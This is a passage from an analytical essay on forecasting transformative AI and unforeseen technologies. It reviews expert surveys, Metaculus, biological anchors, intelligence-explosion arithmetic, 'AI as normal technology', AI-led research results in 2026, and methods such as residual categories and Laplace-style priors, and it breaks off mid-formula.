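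Neither list included a single program that would do many of the tasks. Researchers judged writing essays, answering factual questions and giving explanations as separate tasks, and one chatbot later did all three. A list of capabilities leaves open how engineers will achieve them, but it can still fail to predict that one program will combine them.

The researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023. Their median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts these changes as part of a broad shift towards earlier dates. The review, which language models largely drafted, rates the direction of the shift as a robust signal and specific dates as unreliable. The direction seems more vulnerable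 to herding than they allow, since researchers, market traders and modellers all saw the same chatbots and read one another's forecasts.

The review also defines "high-level machine intelligence" in two different ways. In its summary, the term means machines that outperform people at every task, which is the definition Grace's survey used. Elsewhere it means machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar taken from a different survey.

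### Panels and forecasting platforms

People with proven skill at forecasting have not clearly done better on AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

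The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. The median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but Sarma and colleagues report that the experts disagree widely about specific achievements. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and their overall chance would reach 50% some time later.

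On Metaculus, a website that scores and combines its users' forecasts, the two most popular AGI questions define AGI by specific tasks. The easier question requires a single system that can pass a standard American university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one adds answering questions on any subject at an expert level, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass for human in conversation and explain its choices to judges.

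The combined forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2030 by early 2025, then back to about 2033 in early 2026, while AI was winning mathematics medals. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the harder question and August 2028 for the easier one. A later forecast can be consistent with faster progress in mathematics, because a system has to meet every criterion and progress in mathematics doesn't help it meet others, such as the Lego task. The date therefore depends on the slowest criterion.

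Forecasters can also agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But it notes that someone could expect equally fast progress on tests and still give a late date because they consider the tests a poor guide to human-level AI. Forecasters in the survey it examined predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, but they overestimated progress on several tests. For example, they expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. The 2025 results therefore contradict the common claim that forecasters always underestimate AI.

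Metaculus has a longer record on ordinary yes-or-no questions. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared 1,373 of its forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened. Alexander reports that Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Its users therefore know something about AI, although those questions mostly covered months or a few years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* warns that habits learned on short questions could mislead on long ones. For example, if a disaster has a 2% chance each year, forecasters who always say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2% until it happens.

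### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when somebody could afford it. The amount that a company can in effect use is

effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

She estimated the amount of computation needed using several "biological anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was the computation over the whole evolution of nervous systems, about 10⁴¹. She spread most of her probability over these and over estimates between them based on neural networks, and kept about 10% for the possibility that none was enough. That 10% is a residual category, but it covers only ways for AI to be harder than expected. Her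 median date was about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that researchers would build AGI by some method that nobody yet knew, and that studying the brain was almost no help in estimating how much computation that method would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in the 1980s to predict machines with human-level computing power by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that anyone applying Cotra's method in earlier decades would have had to guess the computing requirements of algorithms that did not exist. He also thought her median date was too late. Karnofsky replied that he used the anchors to set rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it.

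The estimate did get algorithmic progress wrong. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later assessment that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, a given amount of computing becomes 3.7 times as useful at 30% a year and 243 times as useful at 200%, a difference of a factor of about 65. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements, and had said that she trusted her figure for algorithms least.

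This partly supports Yudkowsky. Better methods made the estimate wrong, but they did so by speeding up AI rather than replacing it with something else, so allowing for unknown advances can make an AI forecast earlier as well as later. But many of the gains came from refining a type of neural network published in 2017, which is not quite the unforeseen method he had in mind. Expecting a surprise also did not help researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky works prepare for the rise of large language models, which *Hurdles of using forecasting* notes the institute failed to predict.

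Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, tried to account for an algorithm not yet discovered. Evolution found the brain's learning method using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumed that the discovery was equally likely to come at any power of ten in between. By 2030, developers should have used about a thousand times as many operations as they had by 2025. That would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, giving a chance of up to 20%. He halved this because the model might be wrong, and got a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, before considering shortcuts that would raise it. This method doesn't require naming the algorithm, but the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely is as much a guess as any date.

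### The right name for the wrong machine

Erdil mainly argues that forecasters who correctly name AI still tend to picture the AI of their own day. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Neural networks soon learned many tasks whose rules nobody could write down.

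A few years later, some economists began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines". The AI of the mid-2010s learned from labelled examples to predict, for example, whether a photograph showed a cat or whether a customer would repay a loan, so these economists expected AI to make prediction cheap. They were right that AI would spread, but the systems that spread fastest after 2022 produced text, pictures and computer programs. A language model does technically predict the next word, but the phrase "prediction machines" would not have helped anyone foresee a chatbot. Erdil also reproduces a table of what AI could do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or general question answering.

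The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast shows how this habit can affect an estimate. He expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction of the calculation, language models can affect about 20% of work, companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, and cutting the cost of those tasks by 15% makes them 17.6% more productive.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 = 0.8%

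Erdil considers this reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but objects that AI in ten years will do things that current models cannot do at all. His examples are a few embarrassing cases, and one could collect others in which people expected new abilities that never came. Still, the errors he describes all occurred within about a decade, among people who had picked the right technology. "AI" in a forecast for 2100 may cover machines that differ from today's as much as a chatbot differs from a loan-scoring program.

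### When the score is clear and the answer is not

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI model at first scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing its memory. A forecast in March that AI would score 90% by the end of the year would be true or false depending on which software counts, and few forecasters would have thought to specify it. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

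FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, gave a clearer result. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the collection, leaving 43 problems in this tier. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

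A 2025 forecast that AI would solve every Tier 4 problem by the end of 2026 would have been right, apart from the change to the problems, and almost everyone would agree that it was. Most people who asked about the test wanted to know how close AI was to general intelligence, and they still disagree about that. In September 2026, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Sarma and colleagues explain that higher scores may not settle such arguments, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

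## Whether AI is one technology among many or a source of others

Much of the case for naming AI depends on whether machines can do research, which is a narrower question than which machine counts as AGI, and people may never agree on the latter. An AI system that could invent things would produce many of the advances that critics say nobody can foresee. Someone who forecasts such a system is therefore naming a source of inventions as well as a single invention. This is the main reply to the critique that naming AI is too narrow a guess, because it treats unforeseen technologies as results of AI instead of alternatives to it.

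The reply can make a large difference to the probabilities. Suppose a critic gives a 40% chance that some technology nobody has yet imagined will transform society by 2100. If AI does most of the inventing in three quarters of those cases, the chance of a transformation that would surprise an AI forecaster is only 10%, compared with 30% if AI does so in a quarter of them.

Forecasters could have named a method of invention before AI. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". A forecaster in 1900 who named the industrial research laboratory would have correctly identified the source of nylon and the transistor. But she would have known nothing about either, and her forecast would not have helped anyone prepare for a particular invention.

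### From Good's machine to PASTA

I. J. Good, whose forecast for the twentieth century failed, made the classic argument that AI is a source of other technologies. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

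The first step follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. The definition does not guarantee that the improvements continue, because each one might be harder to find than the last. Good also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Engineers have since built language models without any great advance in understanding either, so his argument about what such a machine would do has held up better than his idea of how people would build it.

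PASTA, the research-automating AI that Karnofsky forecasts, is a less demanding idea. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* says PASTA could be a collection of specialised systems, none of them generally intelligent. Some might write papers, some might look for errors in designs, and others might manage the rest. Together they would only have to match people at research.

Karnofsky expects this to be enough because he thinks the number of human minds limits the pace of innovation, and the human population grows slowly. Companies could copy PASTA systems and run them at different speeds. Some of the systems' ideas would be cheaper ways to make more of them, and the new systems would produce more ideas. As in Davidson's theory of growth, this loop requires machines that can do essentially all of the work, which is a much higher standard than being useful to scientists.

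Karnofsky notes that in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median date for automating AI research was about 2104, 43 years after the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two answers are inconsistent, because AI research is one of those tasks.

The date when AI can do research matters because the reply covers only inventions made after it. Karnofsky gives even odds that something like PASTA will exist by 2060, which could leave more than 30 years in which people lead discovery. Five major technologies missing from the American government's 1937 list came into use within nine years. A similarly unforeseen invention could transform society before AI has invented anything, and a forecaster who had named only AI would have missed it.

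### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate how much faster technology would advance in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows 2.5-fold each year, and that the same amount of computing power does ten times as much work as it did the year before. The research effort that AI could supply therefore grows 25-fold a year. At first this adds little to human research, but once it equals the human total, the combined effort grows at close to the AI rate.

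By their estimate, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. The figure is so high because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Even in their conservative scenario, where AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, it grows about ten-million-fold (5¹⁰) over the decade.

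They then allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by supposing that the required growth is 10,000-fold, which still leaves a surplus of about a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The weak point is that multiplying the requirement assumes extra thought can make up for missing experiments, which it can't do if a field has to wait ten years for a result.

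AI might also keep improving its own software after companies have stopped adding computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. Let r be the number of times software performance doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. For performance to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The AI researchers doing the work are by then twice as productive as they were one doubling earlier, so

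time for each doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months |

A modest difference in r determines whether progress explodes or slows down. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not. They say any such loop must eventually level off, but they believe current software is very far from the limit.

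Their list of challenges that AI might bring, from new weapons to the rights of digital minds, ends with unknown unknowns. They say the list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them", and that new concepts are even harder to predict than new devices. To illustrate, they imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all arriving in the ten years after 1925. In that decade, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come less than a year after the discovery of fission. Politicians and voters would have had to respond at their usual speed, much as if everyone in the real century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

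MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of these developments. They thus accept the critics' main premise but still name AI as the transformative technology. They are forecasting a rate of discovery, so a person who believes them should expect more surprises but has no better idea what they will be.

### Discoveries that are dangerous whoever makes them

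Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, also worries about AI, but he considers science and technology themselves the underlying threat. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple set of instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He expects someone to find one eventually if science continues under present institutions, and he thinks superhuman AI would make that happen much sooner.

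He uses the atomic bomb to show why people might not see such a discovery coming. Anyone who knew no nuclear physics would think it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said the bomb would never go off.

On this view, whether AI obeys its users matters less than many people think. A perfectly obedient system could find a recipe for ruin for whoever asked, and human scientists could find the same recipe without AI, though probably later. The main concern is then an unforeseen advance, as critics who consider AI too narrow a guess argue. But Nielsen also says that if superhuman AI were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem to future generations. Because AI makes the problem urgent, there is good reason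 to name it, even for someone who thinks the harm will come from something else.

Nielsen points out that the danger can also depend on the order of discoveries. Long-range missiles are less of a threat to a country that already has an effective shield against them. AI would probably not speed up every field equally, so it could change the order of discoveries as well as their pace.

His argument is hard to test, as he admits. If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, then finding it did not require superhuman intelligence. He therefore can't give the examples that would best support his case, much as MacIntyre's speaker could not predict the wheel without inventing it. Critics can fairly reply that he would also lack examples if there were no routes that only a superhuman intelligence could find.

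### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI belongs in a class of its own and compare it to electricity and the internet. These general-purpose technologies spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions, so Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will be a source of other technologies in this ordinary sense. They expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades.

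They reach this conclusion by separating the steps between a discovery and its effects. In slides of the same title, Narayanan illustrates four steps with software. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users make simple apps with it, and finally the rest of society adapts, perhaps until everyone has software made to order. According to the essay, the delay occurs because "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

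In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they hardly discuss self-improving AI. They think most limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. A more capable computer would not fix this, because the obstacles are institutional.

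Software already provides some evidence for them. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes work by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "the effects will arrive gradually" to "AI is like earlier technologies". The effects might well be gradual at first and then stop being gradual. The objection identifies a real gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that AI will be different from earlier technologies.

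The argument from slow adoption also works better for some inventions than for others. Most of the benefit of electricity came only after factory owners rebuilt their factories and families wired their homes. Only one government had to adopt the atomic bomb, and the United States used it less than seven years after the discovery of fission. A research laboratory can likewise adopt an AI scientist without waiting for the public. If AI produced many inventions quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about household goods and office work while Nielsen was right about weapons.

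Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the critics' doubts about long-range forecasting. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They say that people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This modesty makes their view hard to refute. They call their thesis "almost tautological", and they say a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it.

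They make a few testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs money but isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so this result counts against the prediction but doesn't quite refute it.

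### Experiments, data and factories

Slow experiments could limit AI even inside the laboratory. Nielsen observes that scientists depend on many observed facts, some of which take a long time to gather, as well as on deduction from first principles. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, four in the laboratory and eight in trials on people. An AI system that did all the laboratory work instantly would shorten development by a third, to eight years, which is far from an explosive speedup.

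MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace of technology is an average across fields. They say that even if medicine did not advance, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth. AI could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest very carefully. These are good reasons to expect some acceleration in almost every field. But a century's worth of progress mainly in mathematics and software would be very different from the progress of the last century. Radar, jet engines, antibiotics and nuclear energy all needed years of physical testing, so AI might be slowest to produce the kind of invention that the 1937 report missed.

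AI development itself has a similar constraint. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss systems such as self-driving cars that have to make mistakes in real conditions to learn from them. Developers must wait for the mistakes to happen, and the public may not want to take part.

Training data could become another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess that a fifth of the companies' computing goes into generating more. If every new skill needs its own data, a system that had automated AI research might still be unable to do chemistry. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on explosive growth, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." That seems likely for data that people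 can produce on request, but less so for results of experiments that take years to run.

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, by a blogger who thinks most people overestimate AI's near-term effects, argues that such barriers cannot hold forever. When earlier machines took over a job, people moved to others. AI may become the first technology to adapt faster than people do, and would then learn the new jobs before they could.

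The essay describes a scenario in which ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they need no building permits and displace no workers. Their number doubles every year for ten years, then every six months for another ten. After these 30 doublings, there are about ten trillion robots in 2075. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario assumes that the robots can build and maintain every part of their own industry, and people who believe in physical bottlenecks doubt this. A reader also objected that present AI doesn't adapt in the way the essay's argument requires. When one model could not read some handwritten documents, the user could do little except wait for a newer model.

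### Other ways to get more researchers

Like Davidson's theory, Karnofsky's does not strictly require AI. He says that digital people, his term for simulated copies of humans, would also speed up invention. Genetic enhancement or devices that link brains to computers might have a similar effect.

AI has a large advantage in timing over biological enhancement. If doctors learned next year how to select embryos for scientific talent, the first resulting children would begin research in about 2050, and there would be few of them. A company can copy a trained model in a day. Biological enhancement could still matter to a forecast for 2100, particularly if governments halted AI but allowed genetic selection. Nielsen warns that enhanced people could also misuse their discoveries, so this route would not solve the problem he raises.

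Scientists using AI tools may be a more immediate prospect than AI that works alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability has always depended on tools, and that better AI will often make people more capable too. If people kept choosing the questions and judging the answers, AI would be a source of inventions in roughly the way microscopes and computers have been. It could still bring many surprises, but human judgement would limit the pace of invention.

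### What AI had discovered by October 2026

AI now does a good deal of research on AI, though most of the figures come from the companies that sell it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how much the company discovers as a result.

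OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. PASTA would require machines to choose the problems too.

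Outside researchers tested something closer to that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A different company's model did about as well on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two ordinary human papers would also more likely than not both be rejected there. Still, the result suggests that AI was much better at carrying out research than at producing conclusions that experts in the subject would accept.

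If AI were already speeding up its own development, overall progress should be accelerating. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024. The difference is too small to show a feedback loop, but one could still exist, because research that Claude led in the summer may not affect released models until later, and progress might have slowed without AI's help.

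The strongest evidence of discovery by AI comes from mathematics. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the papers include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects. If such results hold up, machines have solved problems that defeated able people for decades. The computer-checkable proofs in the papers are written in a formal language called Lean. A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether the result matters.

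Mathematics is also the field where AI should do best, because it needs no laboratory. Both results concern questions that mathematicians had asked long before. Similarly, biologists had wanted protein structures for decades before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting them, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit with more than 200 million predictions.

A disputed case from biology, which initially looked more like an unforeseen discovery, shows how hard it can be to say who discovered something when scientists discuss unpublished work with AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in finding a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times (*Did Anthropic's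 AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). On the group's account, people had noticed the system before Claude worked on it.

In all of these cases, someone had already thought to look for the result. But solving old problems faster can also lead to inventions that nobody had thought to look for. Wilhelm Röntgen was doing fairly ordinary experiments with electrical discharges in 1895 when a screen across the room began to glow, and he discovered X-rays by finding out why. AI that runs more experiments will produce more odd results like this. We can't tell from the mathematics manuscripts whether the AI or its users will recognise which ones are important.

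### What would show the reply right or wrong

The reply holds only if AI finds the idea for a future invention, or brings the invention about decades before people would have done so alone. Playing some part in the work isn't enough. Almost every laboratory now uses computers, but few people would say that computers invented everything made there.

In 2045, a panel of historians and scientists could test the reply fairly by listing the 20 most important technologies that had appeared since 2026 and tracing the origin of each. The results would support the reply if AI had chosen the question or found the central idea in most cases, and if forecasters in 2026 had not mentioned several of the technologies. The reply would fail if AI were doing most of the world's research by then but important inventions were appearing no faster than before. The strongest evidence for the critics would be that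 society had been transformed by something people discovered with little help from AI.

Some evidence should arrive much sooner. Researchers could repeat the Kirgis study with a hundred questions and with judges who don't know which papers came from machines. Epoch's index could climb faster while companies' spending on chips and staff stayed level, which would suggest that the software loop had started. Outside computing, a better sign would be a new material or drug with laboratory records showing that it began with an anomaly an AI system noticed and decided to pursue.

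## Methods for allowing for the unknown

People who make forecasts and plans in 2026 have to allow for important inventions of the next 20 years, even though the origins of those inventions may not be clear until later. The usual methods are to set aside some probability for such inventions, trust one's own reasoning less, start from very general facts, look less far ahead, or choose plans that depend less on any forecast.

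### Leaving room on the list

The simplest method is to add a residual category to the list of possibilities. Toby Ord did this in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He put the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and another 1 in 30 from "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", dangers that people will create but nobody has yet identified. If his risks are independent, leaving out that last entry would lower the total from about 18% to 15%.

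A forecaster can treat transformative technologies the same way. Suppose she gives these chances of transforming society by 2100, and treats them as independent:

| Technology | Transforms society | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 50% |
| Biotechnology | 10% | 90% |
| Other named technologies | 5% | 95% |
| Technologies nobody has named | 15% | 85% |

The chance that none of them transforms society is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one does. The first column doesn't have to add up to 100%, because several technologies could transform society in the same century. Without the last row, the answer would be 57%. The residual category adds only about six points because in more than half of the futures where an unnamed technology transforms society, a named one does too.

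If AI is a source of inventions, the rows are not independent. Suppose an unnamed technology has a 25% chance of transforming society if AI does and a 5% chance if AI doesn't. Its overall chance is still 15%, but the chance of at least one transformation falls to 59%.

The weakness of a residual category is that no list of causes supports the number assigned to it. The car experiment showed that people tend to underestimate the probability of causes they can't see, so a forecaster who picks the number by feel will probably make it too small.

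### Where the 15% could come from

The best way to allow for unknown advances would be to count the technologies that earlier forecasters missed, but nobody seems to have done this for any large set of forecasts. A cruder way is to use the base rate of transformations from any cause. Someone who counts only farming and industry, two transformations in about 10,000 years, could put the rate at 1 in 5,000 a year. That gives a 1.5% chance of another transformation in the 74 years to 2100.

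Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), also assumed two past transformations, but treated another as more likely in years when technology advances faster. Most technological progress is recent, so his upper limit was much higher, about 1 in 130 a year. At that rate, the chance of another transformation by 2100 is 44%. The two answers differ by a factor of 30 because of one assumption about how to weight the past.

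Both figures include AI. To get 15% for unnamed technologies from the higher rate, a forecaster has to assume that they account for a little over a quarter of that rate. As far as anyone knows, nobody predicted farming or the industrial revolution, so history suggests a share of 100%, which would raise the 15% to 44%. But that is only two cases, and people now look for future technologies far more systematically than they did in 1700.

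Davidson also checked that his method did not imply an absurd number of transformations. He supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected the number completed within ten years to average less than 0.5, which is an average chance of less than 0.5% a year for each. A commenter on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested applying his method to other goals, such as mind reading and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Checking the total in this way is useful, but it covers only technologies that people are already trying to build.

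Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good, who later wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next observation is a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose 200 people, without consulting one another, each name the technology most likely to transform society, and 30 technologies get exactly one vote. The chance that the next person names something new is then about 30/200, or 15%. This estimate covers only ideas that somebody already has, so it doesn't account for inventions nobody has thought of. A technology's popularity in the survey also isn't its chance of transforming society.

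A forecaster could therefore defend 5%, 15% or 40%. In the example above, the chance of at least one transformation is 59% with the 5% figure and 74% with the 40% figure. Giving that range is more honest than giving 64% alone.

### Doubt about the argument itself

A forecaster can leave room on her list and still have made a mistake in her reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. To allow for a flaw, they use a standard rule of probability:

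P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose someone multiplies the steps to transformative AI and gets a 2% chance by 2043. A reader thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 30% if it isn't. Her estimate should be

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.016 + 0.060 = 7.6%

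This is nearly four times the original figure, and about four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues developed the method for disasters that experts consider almost impossible, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would then be one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. The assumed rate of flaws is not high, since they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

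An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory. He calculated how long the planet would take to cool, and nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Similarly, an AI forecaster who overlooks an unknown advance will not discover the omission by checking the forecast's calculations.

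The formula changes very confident forecasts the most. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts an incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion. Anyone who knew only the model's result should be much less confident, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than the less than one-in-a-billion chance of losing that it calculates. With the doubts in the AI example, a 95% forecast would fall to 82%.

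Forecasts near 50% hardly change. Karnofsky's 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 would fall to 46%, and a reader who would put the chance at only 5% if his argument failed should still say 41%. To bring 50% down to a small probability, a critic has to show that the argument is probably unsound, rather than just point out that any argument might be.

Ord and colleagues consider P(X|not A) the hardest part to estimate. In the 2% example, changing this probability from 30% to 5% lowers the answer to 2.6%, and changing it to 60% raises the answer to 13.6%. The reader has to estimate it from evidence outside the argument. A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is only 4%, but arguments about AI are seldom that independent.

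### Starting from very little information

That number could come from a prior, the probability someone would give before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson asked what a person should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had since learned only how much effort researchers had made and that AGI hadn't been achieved. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

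He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of failing in each of the next 16 years was

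65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this figure too high, because the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, and n trials have failed, a simple version of his method gives

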